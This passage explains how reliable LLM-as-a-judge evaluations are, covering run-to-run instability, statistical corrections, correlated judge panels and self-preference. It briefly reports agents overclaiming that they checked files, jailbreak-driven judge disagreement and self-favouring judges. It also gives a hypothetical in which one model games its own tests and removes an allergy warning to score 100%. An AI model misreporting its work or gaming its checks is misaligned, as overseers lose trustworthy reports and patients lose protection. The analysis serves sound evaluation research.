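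This was a hard test, because both answers in each pair were good and the judges gave them almost equal scores when grading each one separately. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers, so the 13.6% mixes position bias with chance. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness in a model's output) to zero reduced the flips to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

Setting a model judge's temperature to zero doesn't always make its verdicts much more consistent. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, showing each pair in both orders, and then repeated the test unchanged. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score barely moved, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 in three runs, because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed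 between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

A model judge's verdict can change when the judge is run again. This matters little when a hospital compares two versions of its summariser, because it needs only the average verdict. But it makes a single verdict a poor basis for deciding whether one patient's summary may go out. Most of the unstable verdicts are close calls. In Yorke's test, 43% of outcomes changed where the judge had rated the two answers equal, compared with about 5% where it had rated one clearly better. Running the judge several times can therefore at least identify the cases that a person should check.

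Taking a majority vote over many runs stabilises the verdict. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. But the vote only recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Yorke also made the judge more repeatable by asking for a verdict without reasoning and dropping some of the other instructions. Only 5.6% of outcomes then changed between runs, but this was partly because the judge declared more ties, up from 18.5% to 43.5%.

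Model judges give more consistent verdicts when the question is narrow. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read reports by AI agents that hadn't opened all the files they were supposed to check. It judged whether each agent admitted this, didn't mention it or claimed to have checked every file. Claude judged each of the 774 cases eight times, and gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of them.

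### Specialist fields

Judging some answers, such as advice on a drug interaction, takes expertise that few graduate students have. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool. On questions matched to their specialties, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

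The judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest. Feng and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. This means Gemini put about 73% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the physicians, Claude 63%, and GPT-5.5 40%, which is below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly, while the physicians ranked them last on all five criteria.

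The physicians didn't agree closely among themselves either. Two of them gave the same verdict on about 75% of pairs, with a kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on the fifth. A model judge can't be expected to match individual votes that vary this much. But the rankings pool more than a thousand votes, so noise in single votes can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 moved from the bottom towards the top. The physicians also gave longer answers higher marks for accuracy and completeness. The longer answers may have been fuller, or the physicians may have the same length bias that researchers look for in model judges.

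In medicine, the direction of a judge's errors matters more than their number. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with clinicians on 50 answers, and all four were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 passed 17 answers that this clinician had rejected, and its kappa was 0.26. The two independent clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47 with each other, so part of the gap depends on whose standard the hospital adopts. A safety test would naturally use the stricter standard, by which GPT-5.5 wrongly passed about a third of the answers.

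Results from law look similar. *AppellateGen* (2026), which tests models on writing appeal judgments, compared its judge with four legal experts on 50 cases. It reports a kappa of 0.45 for one categorical verdict and calls this agreement substantial. Yagubyan calls a higher kappa, 0.51, moderate, so the numbers are a better guide than the labels.

Agreement depends less on the subject than on how precisely testers define the criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. The combined verdict of three judges matched the human consensus with a kappa of 0.97 on whether the reply lacked a referral, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished. A referral is either in the text or not, while embellishment is a matter of degree. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws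 in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges with narrowly defined scientific criteria reached kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of agreement among five experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and also found that reliability varied substantially between tasks. The hospital can therefore learn little from a general figure for "medical judging" about how well a judge will find missing allergies.

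### Languages other than English

The most direct official evidence on how well model judges match human judgement across languages comes from a joint test by AI safety institutes and other public bodies. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) asked two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, for harmful help in ten languages. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people then checked its judgements.

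The judge and the people disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili, they disagreed in no more than 5%. This pattern can't be due only to how much text is available in each language, because Japanese has far more than Kiswahili.

These percentages look small partly because most responses were acceptable. Averaged over the languages, people accepted 85% of one model's responses and 74% of the other's, so a judge that accepted everything would have disagreed with them in about 20% of cases. The real judge disagreed almost as often in Japanese, so its 81% agreement rate there isn't reassuring. This comparison is rough because the Japanese acceptance rate may differ from the average.

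The most common cause of disagreement was a response that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. In one example, someone asked whether they could use a lock of a named person's hair for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal considerations and explained what the test would need. The judge accepted this as factual and noted the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail enabled the act. A judge could make that mistake in any language, and such responses caused disagreement in English too. In the other languages, attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safety rules caused the most disagreements wherever the institutes tested them.

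The exercise had few reviewers in most languages, some reviewers changed their minds on a second reading, and the results come from a single run. But a later joint test of AI agents supports the same conclusion. According to the UK AI Security Institute, model judges disagreed with people in about 23% of cases for one model and 28% for another, and in most languages the judges were too lenient.

Other studies find weak agreement across languages even when the questions are not about safety. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that Fu and Liu tested five judges in 25 languages in 2025 and found an average Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two sets of labels, of about 0.3. Values were lower in languages with little available text. Agreement also depends on the form of the question. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual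 Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes results from Indian languages, where agreement between people and models was 0.49 when they chose between two answers and 0.31 when they scored one. Agreement was particularly low in Bengali and Odia.

### What the judge must see

Some faults can't be detected from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system under test retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the same judge was also shown the passages, it flagged the reply immediately, because one passage gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

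Kumar and colleagues repeated this comparison on a large collection of claims that people had checked against source documents. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty claims it caught (sensitivity) and the share of sound claims it accepted (specificity), so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source document and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it scored lower than the cheapest did with it.

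A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer, as in the 2023 maths test, but it can't always replace the source. A news article has many acceptable summaries, and a correct reference summary helped the judge no more than having no source at all. The article itself raised the judge's precision (the share of its complaints that were justified), but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain, probably because the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. The hospital should therefore give its judge the doctor's report and be wary of adding a reference summary.

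A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors, although the step of selecting that text can fail. False alarms fell when Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and made the judge cite one for each complaint, and fell much further when they stated the requirements that the answer had to meet. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they wrote down and tested met their numerical targets, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to other tasks. The benefit of giving the judge the source is better established, since it appeared with all three judges and measuring it didn't depend on another model to match complaints to errors.

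## How much human labelling can a model judge replace?

A model judge that makes mistakes can still give an accurate average score. If testers know how often it passes wrong answers and fails correct ones, they can correct the score for those mistakes. But measuring these error rates requires human labels, and people could instead spend that effort grading a sample of the answers directly. The judge only saves work if the correction needs fewer labels than direct grading would.

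In this section the positive case is a correct answer, whereas in the hospital example it was a dangerous omission. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is therefore the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of wrong answers it fails.

### Correcting the raw score

Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 54 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so it reports a score of 66%. In general:

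expected raw score = q1 × true accuracy + (1 − q0) × (1 − true accuracy)

Collecting the terms gives:

expected raw score = (q0 + q1 − 1) × true accuracy + (1 − q0)

This judge gives a model a score of 0.6 × true accuracy + 0.3. A model with no correct answers scores 30% and a perfect one scores 90%, so the scores span 60 points instead of 100. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 84%. Its true accuracy is 30 points higher than model A's, but its score is only 18 points higher. The judge overrates models with a true accuracy below 75% and underrates those above it.

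Solving the equation for the true accuracy gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true accuracy = (raw score + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges. For model A it gives (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.60, which is correct. The formula requires q0 + q1 to be greater than 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the judge passes correct and wrong answers equally often, so its score gives no information about accuracy. When the sum is only slightly above 1, dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimates.

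Lee and colleagues tried the correction on six chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. They used a tenth of the votes to measure the errors of a GPT-4.1-mini judge and the rest to check the result. The raw scores were inaccurate for all six chatbots, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

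### Why the judge can cost more labels than it saves

The width of the interval comes from the variance of the corrected score, which is approximately:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + a² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

In this formula, p is the raw score, a is the corrected accuracy and n is the number of answers the judge has graded. The calibration set contains m0 wrong answers and m1 correct ones. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance to each side, apart from minor adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for small samples.

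Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the human labels, so those labels limit how narrow the interval can get, however many answers the judge grades. For the judge above, the division at the end then multiplies the variance by 2.8 (1/0.36).

Lee and colleagues give an example with this same judge in which about 200 human labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. But the raw score in that example is 30%, which is what a model with no correct answers would get. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the lower half of the interval is cut off because accuracy can't be negative. Model A's interval isn't cut off in this way, so the formula gives about 560 labels for the same width, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and equal numbers of correct and wrong answers in the calibration set.

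Without a judge, people would need to grade a random sample of about 370 of model A's answers. Using this judge with the Rogan-Gladen correction would take 50% more human labels.

With a better judge, the correction can beat direct human grading. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before this happens for any model. At 90%, the correction is better for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found none good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The task also matters, since even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

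Testers may need fewer human labels if they choose carefully which answers people label. When a model is 90% accurate, the judge's error rate on correct answers matters most, because most of the answers are correct. A calibration set split evenly between correct and wrong answers needs about 640 labels for a 10-point interval, while one with 85% correct answers needs about 430. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling ten answers of each kind to get a first estimate of the error rates, and then choosing the split.

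### How a comparison can reverse

The correction above assumes that testers measured the judge's error rates on answers like those it is grading. This assumption can fail when they compare two models. Suppose model B is slightly worse than model A, but its wrong answers sound more convincing. The judge still passes 90% of B's correct answers but now catches only half of the wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
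|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Raw score | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Corrected with the error rates measured on A | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The raw scores put B 6 points ahead of A, when it is actually 5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on A's answers makes this worse, increasing B's false lead to 10 points. Only calibrating separately, using the judge's error rates on each model's own answers, gets the order right. More test questions won't help, since they would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

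In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same kind of reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. According to the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the raw scores from two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured only on Qwen, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points. All four estimates wrongly favoured Qwen, with 95% intervals that excluded zero.

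The cause was mostly sensitivity. One of the judges, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler derives a formula for the resulting error:

error = [true accuracy × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true accuracy) × difference in specificity] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Each difference is the judge's rate on the model being scored minus the borrowed rate, and the denominator uses the borrowed rates. For model B, this gives −0.45 × (−0.2) / 0.6 = 0.15, which is the error in the table. The denominator is small for a weak judge, so even a modest difference between models produces a large error.

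Measuring the error rates separately for each model removes this bias, but the result isn't always useful. In the biology test, Mistral Large could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones (q0 + q1 − 1 was 0.09). With separate Rogan-Gladen corrections, the interval for the estimated gap ran from −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting q0 + q1 − 1 for each model, and the difference between models, before relying on shared calibration. The problem was clear from these numbers in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be chance, but shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead. Comparisons between models with similar scores therefore need more caution than these checks alone provide.

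A judge can also get the gap between two models right while being wrong about how accurate each one is. On the law questions, Mistral Large put the two models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. It got the gap almost exactly right because it overrated both models by nearly the same amount.

### Using the judge to adjust a human sample

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. But if people have graded 200 of model A's answers, those grades are also direct evidence about A. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses the grades for both purposes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes its basic form. Testers take the judge's average score on a large set of answers, then subtract the difference between the judge's average and the human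 average on a small random sample. If the judge's average for model A is 66% overall and 6 points above the human average on the sample, the estimate is 60%.

A refined version gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = human average on the sample + w × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

For the judge and model A, the best weight w is about 0.64. Suppose people find 57% of the 200 sampled answers correct, and the judge passes 64% of that sample but 66% of all 10,000 answers. The sample was probably a little harder than the full set, so the estimate rises to 0.57 + 0.64 × 0.02, or about 58%. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is just the human average. With a well-chosen weight, the method does no worse than human grading alone, unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, which can do worse.

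The saving depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth when both take the values 0 and 1. With unlimited judge verdicts, the variance falls to (1 − r²) times what the human sample alone would give. Each human label is therefore worth 1/(1 − r²) labels. For model A:

r² = true accuracy × (1 − true accuracy) × (q0 + q1 − 1)² / [raw score × (1 − raw score)]

= 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.36 / (0.66 × 0.34) = 0.385

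Each label is then worth 1/(1 − 0.385), or about 1.6, labels without a judge. The 10-point interval that took about 370 labels without a judge now takes about 230, so people still do most of the labelling.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which prediction-powered estimates have a strictly smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen corrections. Fiedler's data also favour prediction-powered estimates. In mathematics, their estimates of the gap between Gemma and Qwen were within about a point of the true value. In biology, where the judges were much worse, they correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

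The method's disadvantage is that it needs fresh labels for every model. If testers measured the judge's 6-point excess on model A and subtracted it from the 84% score of the model with 90% accuracy, they would get 78%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give the right 90%, provided the judge's error rates were the same for both models. Lee and colleagues chose it because it lets a laboratory calibrate a judge once and reuse the result on models of very different ability. Fiedler objects that testers can't know whether the error rates have stayed the same without labelling some of the new model's answers, which uses up part of the saving.

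### The factor-of-two limit

The same judge becomes less useful as the model under test improves. With the judge, each human label was as useful as 1.6 labels without it on model A, but only 1.3 on the model with 90% accuracy. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

The theorem applies when each answer and each verdict is either right or wrong, people label a random sample of the answers, and the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be correct on average over many repetitions. The judge must also agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly.

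For the 90% model, the judge grades 88% of answers correctly (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7). Following the judge therefore gives the wrong label 12% of the time, while ignoring it and labelling every answer "correct" gives the wrong label only 10% of the time. So even the best use of the judge's verdicts leaves an error rate of at least 10%.

If the best guess about an answer has a probability e of being wrong, the remaining variance is e × (1 − e). Since e is never more than one half, this is at least e/2. An average error of 10% therefore leaves a variance of at least 0.05. Without the judge, the variance was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. At least five-ninths of it remains, so each human label used with the judge is worth at most 9/5, or 1.8, labels used without it. For any such model, the same steps give a limit of twice the model's accuracy, which is always below two.

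A high agreement rate doesn't avoid the problem, because a judge that passes everything can have one and still save no labels.

The limit is tighter when the judge answers each question itself and marks the model correct only if their answers match. If the model gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong, it loses a point for each of those extra correct answers. Dorner and colleagues show that among such models answering yes-or-no questions, the better ones get lower scores. Adding the judge then makes each human label worth at most 1.125 labels used alone.

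Their experiments suggest that the factor of two is hard to reach in practice. On MMLU, an exam similar to MMLU-Pro, yes-or-no verdicts exceeded it only when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two for all six chatbots that GPT-4 judged. Probabilities save slightly more labels than yes-or-no verdicts. In another MMLU test, Dorner and colleagues scored each answer by the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to it. The factor was then slightly above two for a model 5 points less accurate than the judge, but still below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models testers use.

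### Where a judge can save more

The theorem's limit of two depends on how the judge's errors in grading compare with the model's errors in answering. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a fifth of the mistakes could make each human label worth up to ten. The real figure is usually well below the limit. On model A, the judge makes 18 mistakes per 100 answers and the model makes 40, which gives a limit of 4.4, but each label is worth only 1.6.

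Such judges are realistic when the model being tested is weaker than the judge. Companies often deploy small, cheap models and can afford a much stronger one as the judge. Such judges are also realistic when checking an answer is easier than producing one, or when the judge has information that the model lacked, such as a reference answer.

Suppose physicians list the facts that each of the hospital's summaries must contain, and a judge with this list correctly classifies 96% of the sound summaries and 96% of the faulty ones. If 80% of the summaries are sound, each human label combined with the judge's grades is as informative as about 4.5 human labels without the judge. This advantage shrinks as the summariser improves, and falls to about 2.0 labels when 95% of the summaries are sound. Writing the lists also takes physicians' time, but the hospital can reuse them for every new version of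 the summariser, whereas physicians' grades apply only to the summaries they read.

Testers can also accept some bias in the estimate to make it vary less from sample to sample. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. If the true rates lie outside the range, the estimate will be slightly off. This method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. Applying it separately to answers on which the judge was more and less confident reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tried. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is like having about 40% more labels. The largest gains came when labels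 were scarce.

A laboratory could get around the limit by reusing old calibration data if the judge's error rates were the same for every model. It could measure those rates once and then evaluate new models with no new labels. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that testers have to learn the error rates afresh for each model. But a new model that is better than its predecessors may well make different mistakes, and the biology test shows what can happen when the judge's error rates change.

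### Certifying that a failure rate is low enough

A regulator or hospital often needs a yes-or-no decision, such as whether fewer than 25% of summaries have a dangerous omission, rather than an estimate of the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this. The test assumes that the system fails too often, and certifies it only if there is strong evidence against that assumption. Testers set the risk of certifying a system that is over the limit, typically at 5%.

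The judge's flag rate needs a different limit from the true failure rate. The hospital's judge flagged 90% of the dangerous summaries and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. If exactly 25% of summaries were dangerous, it would flag 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30% of them all, so the adjusted limit is 30%. In the earlier example, the true failure rate was 20% and the judge flagged 26%. Comparing that 26% with the original 25% limit would lead to wrongly rejecting the system.

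The test then subtracts a safety margin to allow for chance, including uncertainty in the judge's error rates. With 10,000 judged summaries and the hospital's 200 human labels (40 dangerous summaries and 160 sound ones), the margin is 3.6 points, so the system passes if the judge flags fewer than 26.4%. By these formulas, a system with a true failure rate of 20% would pass about 57% of the time, compared with about 49% in a test using only the 200 human labels. If the hospital knew the judge's error rates exactly, the system would pass almost every time, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from having so few human labels.

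When failures are rarer, the judge can make the test worse. Suppose the limit is 10% and the true failure rate is 5%. With the same judge and 200 human labels, the test passes the system about 57% of the time, compared with about 84% using human labels alone. Most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can hide the difference between 5% and 10%. The rare-failure case is more relevant to a hospital, which would want a limit much lower than 10% for dangerous omissions.

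*Noisy but Valid* also reports that tests based on prediction-powered inference are usually more likely to certify a good system than the paper's own test is. The advantage of the paper's test is that it shows how the judge errs, which helps testers decide whether to replace the judge. In experiments on toxic comments, combining several differently worded instructions produced a better judge than using one, and made the test more likely to certify a good system.

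The 5% risk is only approximate when there are few labels, and the approximation is least reliable when the calibration set contains only a handful of failures. The figure also holds only if testers chose the judge before looking at the calibration set. If they try ten judges on the same 200 summaries and keep the one with the best results, part of its apparent accuracy will be luck, and bad systems will pass the test more often than they should. Testers therefore need separate labels for choosing the judge, which reduces the amount of human work it saves.

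## Does adding more judges remove the errors?

A panel of model judges that votes on each answer can outvote a mistake only if most of the judges don't make it. Panels are an appealing way to remove errors because human labels are expensive and extra model judges cost little.

Suppose three judges each misjudge 10% of the hospital's summaries. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of summaries (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), and a majority of nine judges would be wrong on fewer than one in a thousand. If all the judges err on the same summaries, the majority is wrong on 10% of all summaries, however many judges vote.

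The error correlation between two judges is 0 if they make mistakes independently and 1 if they make mistakes on exactly the same cases. Real panels fall in between. For two judges with 10% error rates, a correlation of 0.44 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about half the time.

If every pair of judges has the same correlation, a panel of n judges is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

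The formula comes from the variance of the panel's average error. Compared with n independent judges, correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1) × correlation, so the panel is only as informative as a smaller independent one. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two, independent judges. Adding more such judges barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

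### Nine judges, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from their most common answer.

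The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The real judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even on the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

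Many of these pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges. Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, where each pair of answers has a fixed label. The correlation there was 0.44, the figure used in the calculation above, and the majority vote (92.7%) was less accurate than the best single judge (95.5%).

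The obvious remedies didn't work. Keeping only the best judge from each model family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict raised the correlation to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates inferred from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

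Like Kohli's judges, other models tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. Two models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company, or if both were accurate, even when they came from different companies.

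*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that, like kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given two models' accuracy. The study compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this.

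Newer models continue the trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels judge the same 400 RewardBench pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
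| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors are so correlated that together they count as fewer than one and a half independent judges. Part of this correlation may come from wrong labels, because when a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly appear to err together. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges already make many mistakes. For judges that disagree with only 8% of the labels, a few wrong labels could affect the correlation much more.

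The table also shows that a higher effective number doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. The mixed panel has by far the most independent information, but its majority vote is slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest judges because the small models are often wrong.

Ignoring the correlation can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. When ten judges vote on 100 pairs, their 1,000 votes are not independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated the votes as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

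In specialist fields, a majority vote can discard the right answer even when one of the models gives it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On questions models got wrong, an average of 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong option.

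### Does a judge favour its own work?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of its model family. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings, and found differences ranging from −38% to +90%. But a judge's high ratings of its own answers may be accurate. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a "gold" judgment, which stands in for the answer's real quality.

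The gold judgment is most trustworthy when a program can supply it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether computer code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. They compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of the others' has a ratio of 1.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20, although GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On simpler instructions, such as not using commas, most ratios were close to 1.

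A strong model's failures may be harder for any judge to spot, but when Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how difficult they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. These two figures are less certain because the reference was a vote of five models.

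Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter control. A judge that couldn't solve a question may be unable to grade anyone's answer to it, so they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and counted only the extra support the judge gave its own answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. But it persisted in some of the larger models. On a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points.

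Authorship labels can create a bias where there was none. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story ingredients from a fixed list, so that writing style couldn't reveal which model had made each selection. When the models judged the selections without labels, they showed no general preference for their own, after accounting for differences in the selections' quality and the judges' strictness. But the same selection scored about 0.4 points higher on a 7-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Testers should therefore hide authorship from the judge. Because the selections contained no prose, the experiment couldn't test whether judges favour a familiar writing style.

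*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging and never testing it, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve the bias. Goel and colleagues' results support the warning. All nine of their judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company is still an open question, as Hall and Thompson (2026) note in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

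### One model in every role

The risk is greatest when one model writes the test, answers it, grades the answer and proposes the fix. Suppose the hospital's system must warn patients when a prescription conflicts with an allergy. The antibiotic Augmentin contains amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, but the model has learned that Augmentin is safe for people allergic to penicillin.

When asked for test cases, the model generates one in which a patient with a penicillin allergy is prescribed Augmentin, with "no warning needed" as the expected answer. The same model then summarises the patient's report and includes an instruction to take Augmentin twice a day. Used as the judge, it passes the summary because it matches the expected answer. In a repeat run, the summary includes the correct warning, and the judge marks this as a false alarm. The model then proposes a fix, an instruction not to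 warn penicillin-allergic patients about Augmentin. The score rises to 100%, but the system no longer gives the warning that would have protected the patient.

Comparing the expected answers with a pharmacist's list of penicillins would expose the error, as would giving the judge the list. A judge from another developer would catch the error only if that model hadn't learned the same falsehood.

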